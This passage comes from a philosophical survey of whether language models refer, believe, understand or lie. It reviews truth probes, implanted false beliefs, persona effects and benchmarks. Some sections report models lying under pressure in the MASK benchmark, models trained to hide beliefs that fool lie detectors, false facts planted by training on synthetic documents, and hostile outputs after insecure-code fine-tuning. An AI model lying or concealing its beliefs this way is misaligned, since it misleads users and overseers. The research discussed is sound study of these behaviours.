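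He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, since it fires while the fly is in view and stops when the fly has gone. Texas is only a distant cause of the model's Texas state, and nothing happening there now affects that state. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. They soon use "outside" to mean a lethal vacuum and talk about dust storms instead of rain. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what they have written.

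The Mars story shows that the model is out of date, but an out-of-date state can still refer. An explorer who has had no news for a year may think that the old prime minister is still in office, and the belief is still about that person. Requiring a live connection would also rule out thoughts about Socrates, because he is dead.

Cojocariu can reply that a child has watched and chased cats before she learns the word "cat". He thinks that reference consists in coordinating this kind of experience with the community's use of words, and that training on large batches of text or pictures can't provide such experience. This position is close to Harnad's, and it needs a reason to think that reference, and not only understanding, requires experience. The frog example doesn't give one, because Cojocariu holds that animals without language can be connected with the world without representing anything.

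He concludes that no test in language could distinguish a system with this experience from one that had merely mastered language well enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, since they also hold that the answer depends on a system's history.

### Grounding as a matter of degree

Two recent proposals ask how far a system is grounded, and in what respects. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, describe an audit that gives a system several separate results:

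- whether the mechanisms that connect symbols with meanings belong to the system, and whether it acquired them through its own learning or evolution
- how close the meanings of its symbols and combinations of symbols are to those the auditor has declared correct
- whether a given mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training kept it for that reason
- how much the meanings shift when someone disturbs the input or the internal states
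- whether new combinations mean what their parts would lead you to expect.

They tried the audit on a simulated agent that had learned, by trial and reward, to reach places on a ten-by-ten plane. Each command combined one of two coloured landmarks with one of four directions, so "RED WEST" meant the point one unit west of the red landmark. The agent succeeded if it came within 0.5 of the target. It had practised six of the eight commands and succeeded on seven. It failed on "RED WEST", which it hadn't practised, missing the target by 0.58. Adding up its own interpretations of "RED" and "WEST" would have brought it close enough, so the mistake was in how it combined them.

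Quigley and Maynard then disabled the mechanism that takes in the second word and measured the difference:

P(success | mechanism on) − P(success | mechanism off) = 0.875 − 0 = 0.875

The mechanism was clearly needed, and reward for reaching the target drove the training. But they list the mechanism's history as "uncertified" because the test shows what it does now, not why training kept it. They also leave open whether this kind of training is selection at all, since it calculates adjustments to one set of parameters instead of choosing among rival sets.

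They suggest investigating the history by retraining a system with different rewards. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model with judges who reward accuracy and another with judges who reward only politeness. If the Texas state survived equally well in both, accuracy probably wouldn't be what preserved it.

The audit assumes that the auditor has declared the right meanings. Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that a good score may show only that the system conforms to the auditor's interpretation, and leave other theories to explain how a state comes to mean anything.

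*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, by the physicist Joo Yull Rhee, treats reference as having many parts. Rhee thinks it is misleading to picture reference as a single hook between a word and an object. A person's reference to Texas involves a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and a readiness to accept correction. A model lacks the memories and perceptions, but training turns the traces that people's profiles leave in text into numerical relations.

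Rhee's proposal doesn't include a scale. Rhee would look for stable internal structures that affect a model's output, such as features for particular places and neurons involved in recalling facts. Rhee assumes that we judge whether others refer by what they can publicly do with words, and that human writing already refers. Rhee calls the result "derivative" reference, and so can accept Cojocariu's point that the model's connection with the world is borrowed, without concluding that the model has no such connection.

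A rich profile may be better evidence of knowledge than of reference. Luke could refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Similarly, a model with only a few crude states for Texas might refer to it as fully as a model with thousands, if those states had the right history.

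## What turns a meaningful state into a belief

A model's internal state for Texas could refer to Texas without the model believing anything about Texas, since the same proposition can be believed, doubted or imagined. If a user asks a chatbot to continue a story in which Houston is the capital of Texas, the network presumably needs a state that represents Houston as the capital to produce the next chapter, but it would be odd to call that state a mistaken belief about geography.

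Russell thought a meaningful state becomes a belief when the believer has a feeling of assent towards its content. Nobody knows how to look for such a feeling in a network, and most later accounts of belief leave it out.

### Three accounts of belief

On the functional-role account, a belief is an internal state that has content and a particular causal role. Perception and other people's reports produce it, it combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and together with desires it causes actions. If the Londoner believes that a tram is coming and remembers that the next tram is the last, she concludes that this is the last tram and picks up her bag. If she only imagines that a tram is coming, she stays on the bench.

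On the dispositional account, to believe something is to fit a certain pattern of dispositions. The Londoner would step back from the track, say "yes" if someone asked whether a tram was coming, and be surprised if a bus turned up. It doesn't matter what inside her produces these dispositions. Someone can fit only part of the pattern, like a man who sincerely says that flying is safe but grips the armrest at every take-off. On this account, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether he believes flying is safe.

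Interpretationists look at everything a system does and work out which beliefs and desires would predict it, assuming the system acts rationally. They have to assign beliefs and desires together, because the same action can fit different combinations. A woman who runs from a tram stop may believe the tram has left and want to catch the next one up the road, or believe an inspector is coming and want to avoid a fine. Interpretationists can choose between these explanations only by looking at more of her behaviour.

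In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and looks each reply up. It has the conversational dispositions of a person, and crediting it with beliefs would predict its replies quite well. But nothing in it combines two pieces of information to reach a third, so it has no beliefs on the functional-role account. Supporters of the other two accounts have to either accept that it has some or add a condition about how a system produces its behaviour.

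### If the words don't refer

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a chatbot's words mean nothing because it lacks the right intentions, could the chatbot still have beliefs?

On the functional-role account, a system whose words don't refer to anything could still have beliefs, as long as its internal states mean something. Ramsey's chicken, for example, has a belief but no words. If the internal states don't refer to anything either, a state might combine with others and control the output exactly as a belief would, but it wouldn't be about anything. Anyone who thinks, like Piantadosi and Hill, that content consists mostly in conceptual role can resist this conclusion, because on that view the role helps to supply the content.

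The dispositional account gives a less clear answer, since nearly all of a chatbot's dispositions are to output words. Its disposition to say that a tram is coming is relevant to whether it believes this only if the words mean that a tram is coming. If they mean nothing, the chatbot is merely disposed to produce certain words, as a parrot is disposed to produce certain sounds. A system that also made a connecting bus wait whenever a tram was due would have a disposition that concerns trams, whatever its words mean.

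Interpretationists first look for the beliefs that make the best sense of the system as a whole. Its words then mean whatever fits those beliefs. On this view, if crediting a chatbot with beliefs about trams predicts its behaviour best, it has those beliefs. This conflicts with Russell's derivative-reference thesis, which holds that the meanings of the parts come first.

### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

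Economists measure people's beliefs by paying them for good forecasts. Someone who announces probability x might receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A person who is 80% sure then expects 84 cents from saying so and only 80 cents from claiming certainty, so honesty pays. But a language model can't spend money, and it isn't clear that it would want to. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs in the model's internal states, and propose four conditions that such a state should meet:

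- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly mark true sentences as true, on questions where the model's training should have given it the answer. Disputed questions, such as whether people have free will, are no use for this test.
- **Coherence.** If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike.
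- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and plants.
- **Use.** The model should use the state to produce its output, in the way that someone uses a belief.

In one of their examples of a model using a state, a prompt says that it is raining and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

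All four conditions come in degrees. Accuracy may seem too demanding, because someone who has been lied to all their life still has beliefs, even if they are false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only *reasonable* beliefs, but decided that truth is much easier to test and better explains why a model performs well. They also acknowledge that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about plants in another. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that represents truth.

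Coherence and use come closest to separating belief from supposition, but a supposition can also be coherent, and a writer can use one to plot a novel. None of the four conditions explains how a state comes to be about something, such as Paris. The same two philosophers treat doubts about reference as a somewhat separate matter in the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024). A state could therefore meet all four conditions, and we would still need one of the theories of reference to explain what gives it its content.

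### How a truth probe works

The usual tool for finding such a state is a truth probe, a small program that tries to tell from a model's internal states whether a sentence is true:

1. Researchers collect sentences with agreed answers, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. They run each sentence through the model and record the vector for its last word in one of the later layers. By then the vector can carry information about the whole sentence.
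3. They train the probe on these vectors and the correct labels. It never receives the sentences themselves.
4. They test it on sentences about a new topic.

The simplest kind of probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's vector, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. In effect, the probe looks for a direction in the model's space that leads from falsehood to truth.

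In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained slightly more complicated probes on five topics at a time and tested them on a sixth, with good results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with another model, LLaMA 30b, and their probes classified 81% to 83% of sentences about science correctly. When they added "not" to some of the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. New probes trained on the original science sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies still classified only 53% to 60% correctly.

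So the probes had found something that matches truth in simple sentences but not in sentences containing "not". Training on more varied sentences can fix this failure, but not its cause. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and for those sentences, being true coincides with being "true and easy to check online" and with being "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that detected any of these properties would pass the test. This resembles the disjunction problem.

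Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method gives the probe a sentence and its negation and trains it to make this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's number for the sentence and p⁻ its number for the negation. The first term is small when the two add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA, the quantity became very small but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe for the last layer had learned to detect the word "not", giving plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whether they were true or not.

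Logic alone can't prevent this sort of result, because the probability that a claim is true *and commonly believed* and the probability that it is false *or not commonly believed* also add up to 1.

A probe could be accurate without detecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips. His forecasts contain information from the uncle's head, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps buying shares according to his own beliefs. So whether the model uses a state matters as a separate condition for belief.

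Probes have improved since 2023 but haven't solved the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hide beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on internal states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

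### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether talk of belief predicts what models do, without looking inside them. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each:

- medical profiles from a US health survey, where the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease;
- transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, where the unknown was whether a certain player was one;
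- descriptions of social science experiments, where the unknown was which of two groups would score higher on average.

For each case they asked a model for 16 different outputs. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a choice between five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt might tell the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third. Another states that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offers a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. Anyone who simply maximises the expected result should give the same answer to all three.

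Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers about one patient. For a yes-or-no question j, their model is

logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(z) means log(z / (1 − z)). The values of αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the question and stay the same for every patient, while z belongs to the patient and stays the same for every question. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They tied the scale of z to the probabilities that the model stated, so that z can serve as a degree of belief.

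They fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on new ones. They worked out z from a model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the prediction ranks a patient the language model answered "yes" about above one it answered "no" about. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

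One hidden number seemed to be enough, since adding a second made almost no difference. For the most capable models, the equations also worked on a subject and a way of posing the decision that were not used to fit them. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of using all the other answers. Weaker models were more easily swayed by wording, and often needed a higher probability to say "yes" when the decision was framed as a bet.

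Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They don't claim to have shown that models believe things in whatever sense philosophers finally settle on. They tested only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people.

A simple program would do very well on part of this test. It could calculate kidney risk from age and blood pressure, and answer each question by comparing the risk with a cut-off. That one number would explain all its answers about patients, but few people would credit the program with beliefs. It couldn't also answer questions about werewolves. The range of subjects therefore matters more than high scores on any one of them.

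### Facts that researchers implanted

Researchers can also study belief by giving a model a new one and testing how far its effects extend. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour, to absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers compared three methods: a prompt that presented the claim as convincingly as possible, direct changes to selected parameters, and further training. The training data mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages with 40,000 AI-written documents, including news articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true.

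One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. Asking about the temperature directly would test only whether the model could repeat the claim, so Slocum and colleagues also asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They then challenged the claim, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, or by having another AI argue against the claim over four turns.

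Directly changing parameters worked poorly. With either of the other two methods, the model used the claims in related tasks. When challenged, the prompted model often stopped asserting the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept asserting all but the most absurd claims and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a smaller test with another model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning sometimes included the usual advice of 350°F but still ended with 450°F.

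This is quite close to the difference between supposing and believing. The model went along with the claims in the prompt, but it held on to those it got from the documents. A standard truth probe mostly failed to detect this difference, classifying all but the most absurd claims as true after either method. A state that a probe classifies as true may therefore be one that the model is only supposing.

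Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones, and trained probes to detect the false ones. The probes detected most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training ended and three of the five about other recent events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the false documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal text does, and the probes may have relied on those words.

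The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The dispositional account can easily describe this case, because the model, like the nervous passenger, fits only part of the pattern for believing the law. An interpretationist has more trouble saying what the model believes about gravity, because no single consistent belief predicts both behaviours.

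### Paris, New York and the model's answer

Use is the hardest condition to test from the outside. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested it in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) by making two answers compete. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital of France. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

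To measure which answer dominated the reasoning, they copied the model's internal states, one at a time, into a separate run of the same model. That run began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and the copied state took the place of the next word. If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted that state as encoding Paris. A model's score was the share of states that encoded the true answer minus the share that encoded the false one.

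| Prompt before the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |

These are the median scores for 300 questions. Merely mentioning that New York is a city lowered them much less, to 0.34 and 0.49.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then strengthened the states for the answer that the model hadn't chosen. This shifted the odds between the two answers towards the strengthened one in 66.7% to 85.4% of trials, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages include shifts too small to change what the model said.

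They also gave the models 30 labelled examples and asked them to judge whether an answer's dominance in their own states was low, medium or high. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, against 33% by chance. When the researchers added a state for the false answer without changing the text, Gemma rated that answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Such reports therefore depend at least partly on the model's internal state.

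These results are good evidence that internal states guide answers, but they don't show that the states are beliefs in the ordinary sense. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that emerges in the model's states and guides its response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. A novelist's thoughts about an imaginary capital would also meet that definition. A state that encodes only "New York" isn't a belief *that* New York is the capital of France, since the same state could occur in a denial. An answer that the model mentions only to reject should appear briefly, so averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

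### Who the believer would be

A belief has to have a believer. A single trained model may take part in thousands of conversations at once, and it can be an optimist in one and a pessimist in another. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates for the believer.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the trained model as the thing that would have beliefs, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations to fit one character. He also rejects the computer that runs it, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from Texas, and each server handles many conversations. This leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who are interpretationists, also attribute beliefs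 and desires to instances, because no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything the model does.

Some services switch models mid-conversation. Chalmers thinks the believer is a "thread" that continues through such changes. Beckmann and Butlin argue instead that a new mind, if there is one at all, replaces the old one. Their example is the line that Claude planned to end with "rabbit". If a new model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the internal states that carried this plan, and might finish with "grew into a lifelong habit".

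Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, meaning a stable character with its own values and beliefs. Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave hostile or dangerous answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. In another study, the direction in a model's states that seemed to mark claims as true changed with the persona. If what a model marks as true depends on its persona, a conversation in which the persona changes might contain two believers, one after the other. Alternatively, every conversation with the same persona might involve the same believer.

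A small experiment used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After the stored states from its earlier replies were slightly altered, with the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" every time.

A persona differs from a role that a model plays. When a model plays Charles Darwin, the states that mark claims as true stay largely the same, much as an actor who plays a king doesn't come to believe that he has a kingdom. But the case for personas as believers isn't decisive. After a brain injury, the railway worker Phineas Gage's personality changed so much that his friends said he was "no longer Gage", yet most people still think he was the same man. As Beckmann and Butlin admit, a new persona also keeps access to everything the old one had worked out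 in the conversation.

Some beliefs may belong to the whole model and others to a single conversation. The implanted claim about cakes is in the model's parameters, so every conversation starts with it. A belief about one patient arises in one conversation, and Smolin and Wilder found that it can depend on how that conversation goes. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked them for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. If a chatbot connected to live departure data ever believed that a tram was coming, the belief would presumably belong only to the conversation that had received the data.

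### Whether a useful description is enough

A sceptic can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that any model has beliefs about kidneys or cakes. In Smolin and Wilder's equations, z is a number that links 16 answers. They interpret it as a degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease, but the equations would make the same predictions if they called it the degree to which the profile resembles profiles that people describe as unhealthy. Similarly, the best way to beat a chess program may be to treat it as wanting to protect its queen, but this could be only a convenient way for its opponents to think. The sceptic can therefore argue that coherent behaviour makes it useful to describe a system as having beliefs without showing that its states are about anything.

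Interpretationists reply that the sceptic is asking for something more than belief. If the Londoner behaves in every situation like someone who believes a tram is coming, nobody asks for further proof that she has a belief about trams. Describing the model in terms of belief is also useful well beyond the 16 questions. Anyone who knows what kidney disease is can predict roughly how the model will answer questions about blood tests or dialysis and, if it can book appointments, which patients will turn up at the clinic. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the rival explanation that models rely entirely on memorisation and shallow shortcuts.

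This is a good reply to someone who relabels z arbitrarily, but it works less well against the suggestion that a model tracks what people write. In Williams's example, Poland has changed its capital and few people have noticed. A model that still answers "Warsaw" may have a false belief about Poland and want to tell the truth, or it may have a true belief about what people write and want to match it. Both descriptions predict the same answer until someone shows the model good evidence of the move. Only a model that wanted to tell the truth would then change its answer, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

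Further behaviour may therefore decide between two descriptions of a model's beliefs. But if the descriptions agreed about everything the model would ever do, an interpretationist would have to say there was no fact about which beliefs it had, much as Dennett said of Jones and the schmorses. Anyone who thinks there must be such a fact has to look for it outside behaviour, such as in what training selected the model's states to do.

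## What it takes to understand, assert or lie

Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, though she understands very little about them. You can also understand the sentence "Houston is the capital of Texas" without believing it. So a chatbot's words could refer to things it doesn't understand, and it could understand sentences it doesn't believe.

### Three kinds of understanding

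When people say that the Londoner understands "a tram is coming", they may mean any of three things:

- **Correct use.** She says it on suitable occasions and responds suitably when others say it. Russell's practical understanding is of this kind, and so is his theoretical understanding, if replying with the right words counts as use.
- **Grasp of truth conditions.** She knows what would have to happen on the street for the sentence to be true.
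- **Conscious comprehension.** She experiences the words as meaningful, as she wouldn't if they were in a language she didn't know.

A system can use words correctly within a narrow range without understanding them in any richer sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) describes a program that produces pictures on request, such as a "red circle on the sea", from a menu of three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. It could get all 27 combinations right just by matching words to the menu. Understanding may also occur without awareness, as when a driver deep in conversation brakes at a "Stop" sign. Havlík reports that the philosopher Anders Søgaard uses this kind of unconscious understanding to argue that a language model needn't be conscious to understand language.

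The arguments about grounding bear most directly on knowledge of truth conditions. If nothing in a system is connected with trams, the system can't know what would make "a tram is coming" true, however well it uses the sentence. Correct use can be tested directly, and Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would fail at it has held up badly. Searle's Chinese room argument relies largely on conscious comprehension, since his evidence that he doesn't understand Chinese is that he isn't aware of understanding it. Dretske's and Millikan's theories might explain how a state comes to be about trams, but they wouldn't show that anything in the system is conscious.

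*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains" but not with human-like, experiential understanding. Most experiments test functional understanding.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the reason that exams work for people. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, all with the same mistake. People misunderstand things in only a few ways, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few questions. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no human could get them all right without understanding the concept. A model has "potemkin" understanding, named after the fake villages, if

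f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

Here x is a piece of text, such as a definition or a poem. The function f(x) is 1 if the model treats x as a valid use of the concept and 0 if it doesn't, f\* gives the correct value, and S is the keystone. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when completing a poem, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

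The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models got about 28% of classification questions wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They also failed about 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one.

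Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification figure as 0.55, having doubled it so that guessing would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this inflates the numbers, but it halves all three figures when only the classification figure had been doubled.

The post's better objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding correct classifications to the keystone, which made success on further questions only modestly more likely. They also list mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make. But neither measures how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would fail to write one. Human baselines can also be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026)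 argues that an earlier comparison of reading comprehension overestimated people and underestimated models.

The definition of potemkin understanding is also very strict, because a single wrong verdict makes f differ from f\*. By that standard, a poet who miscounts syllables once doesn't understand haikus. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model's failing in ways people don't would prove a lack of understanding only if understanding were all or nothing. The results still show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept.

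A second experiment compares each model with itself, so it doesn't need a human baseline. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it as one or the other in a separate query. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, which generates reasoning before it answers.

### Later tests

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. Later studies have looked for similar gaps in other tasks and found that their size varies a lot. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time on one test but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this knowledge. On a second test, every model's gap was below 9 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at applying what it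 knew than at stating it.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two models on problems about sellers competing over location. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy about 30% of the time but applied it in only 1 of 135 cases. In one version of the task, the newer GPT-5-mini applied the right strategy as often as it described it, but each rate was only 25.9%.

Models may fail some questions because they reason too little before answering, rather than because they lack a concept. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about the most complex plausible sentences, Claude scored 18.0% when it answered without reasoning first and 58.8% when it reasoned.

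Other differences concern how closely a model's understanding resembles a person's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models, when asked to list properties of abstract concepts, gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people do, and that larger models did no better. One would expect this of a system that has read about grief but never grieved, though such a system could still use the word "grief" correctly.

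### The whole-hog argument

Cappelen and Dever think that philosophers should start from what models plainly can do. The argument of Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, is roughly:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it understands you and tells you that it's Paris.
2. Mental capacities come together. Whatever reliably answers various questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
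3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans.

They leave consciousness aside. They treat the first premise as a simple observation, like noticing that a friend has understood you, which requires no theory of mind or brain scan.

The argument is weakest in assuming that we can observe ChatGPT answering questions. We can observe that it outputs "Paris", but Russell's calculator also outputs the right product for any two numbers you enter. If that counts as answering questions, the second premise implies that the calculator has knowledge, beliefs and goals. Otherwise, answering requires something more than reliably correct outputs, and we need to know whether ChatGPT has it.

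Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT does far more than a calculator, since it plans weekends in Paris and revises its answers when someone corrects it. An interpretationist may find this sufficient. But Block's imaginary lookup machine could do the same, and on the functional-role account it has no beliefs. So whether the observation is correct depends on a theory of mind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) similarly traces disputes about these models to deeper disagreements about language and cognition.

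Cappelen and Dever also describe a "performance–existence fallacy", the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks mental capacities. Children give irrelevant answers and adults remember things that never happened, yet they all have minds. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few silly mistakes prove that a model has no mind. It is less effective against the potemkin results, which concern particular concepts. If writing good haikus is evidence that a model understands haikus, then failing to write them has to be some evidence that it doesn't:

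if P(understands | succeeds) > P(understands), then P(understands | fails) < P(understands).

### False outputs and assertions

Suppose a chatbot outputs "The last tram leaves at 23:40", when in fact it leaves at 23:10. Calling this output false assumes that the words mean something, because a meaningless string can't be true or false. It doesn't assume that the chatbot believes them, since a misprinted timetable can be false even though it has no beliefs. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that outputs mean nothing, the output isn't false, though it may still cause someone to miss the tram. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes a middle position, treating the outputs as meaningful but questioning the whole-hog view.

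To assert something is to vouch for it. You can read a sentence aloud from a worksheet without committing yourself to it, but when you assert it, you present yourself as believing it or having grounds for it. This explains why it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942. The sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without your knowing, but in the second half you take back what you vouched for in the first. Liars also assert things, so you can assert something without believing it, as long as you present yourself as believing it.

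*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models recognise this, using 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" and asking whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Like people, the models generally accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds the rest as her own comment. This raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. It had much less effect on ordinary sentences, so the increase wasn't just a general tendency to accept anything said in a classroom.

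The researchers then compared how the models answered in Robin's place with how they interpreted her. In one case, her evidence shows that the gate is closed, but she believes it isn't. When the models spoke as Robin, they answered only that the gate isn't closed. But when they were listeners, they treated "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" as something a person in her position might say. Some models named Moore in over 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

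Even a perfect score wouldn't show that models make assertions. A ten-year-old may know exactly what a contract commits an adult to and still be unable to make a binding one. If asserting something means being answerable for it, then whether a chatbot makes assertions depends partly on whether anyone can hold it responsible for what it says. A chatbot may withdraw its claim about the last tram when one passenger corrects it, then repeat the claim to the next passenger.

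### Lying and the MASK test

A lie, on the usual definition, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to accept as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this into a test:

1. They give the model a prompt that puts pressure on it to say something false. For example, it might have to write a press statement that would look better with a lower figure for poverty in the United States.
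2. Separately, they ask for the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares them.

The test counts a lie when a model's statement under pressure differs from the answer it gives without pressure. It doesn't count evasive replies, or cases where the unpressured answers are inconsistent. This separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but not lying. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models may do better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran the public part of the test on 12 models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty.

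The test assumes that B is a belief. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a model without beliefs can't lie by their definition, and they support the assumption by checking that the model's answers are consistent. But consistent answers don't establish belief, since a misprinted timetable also shows the same wrong time whenever it is read. The test also assumes an intention to mislead, which they built into the prompts and didn't check separately.

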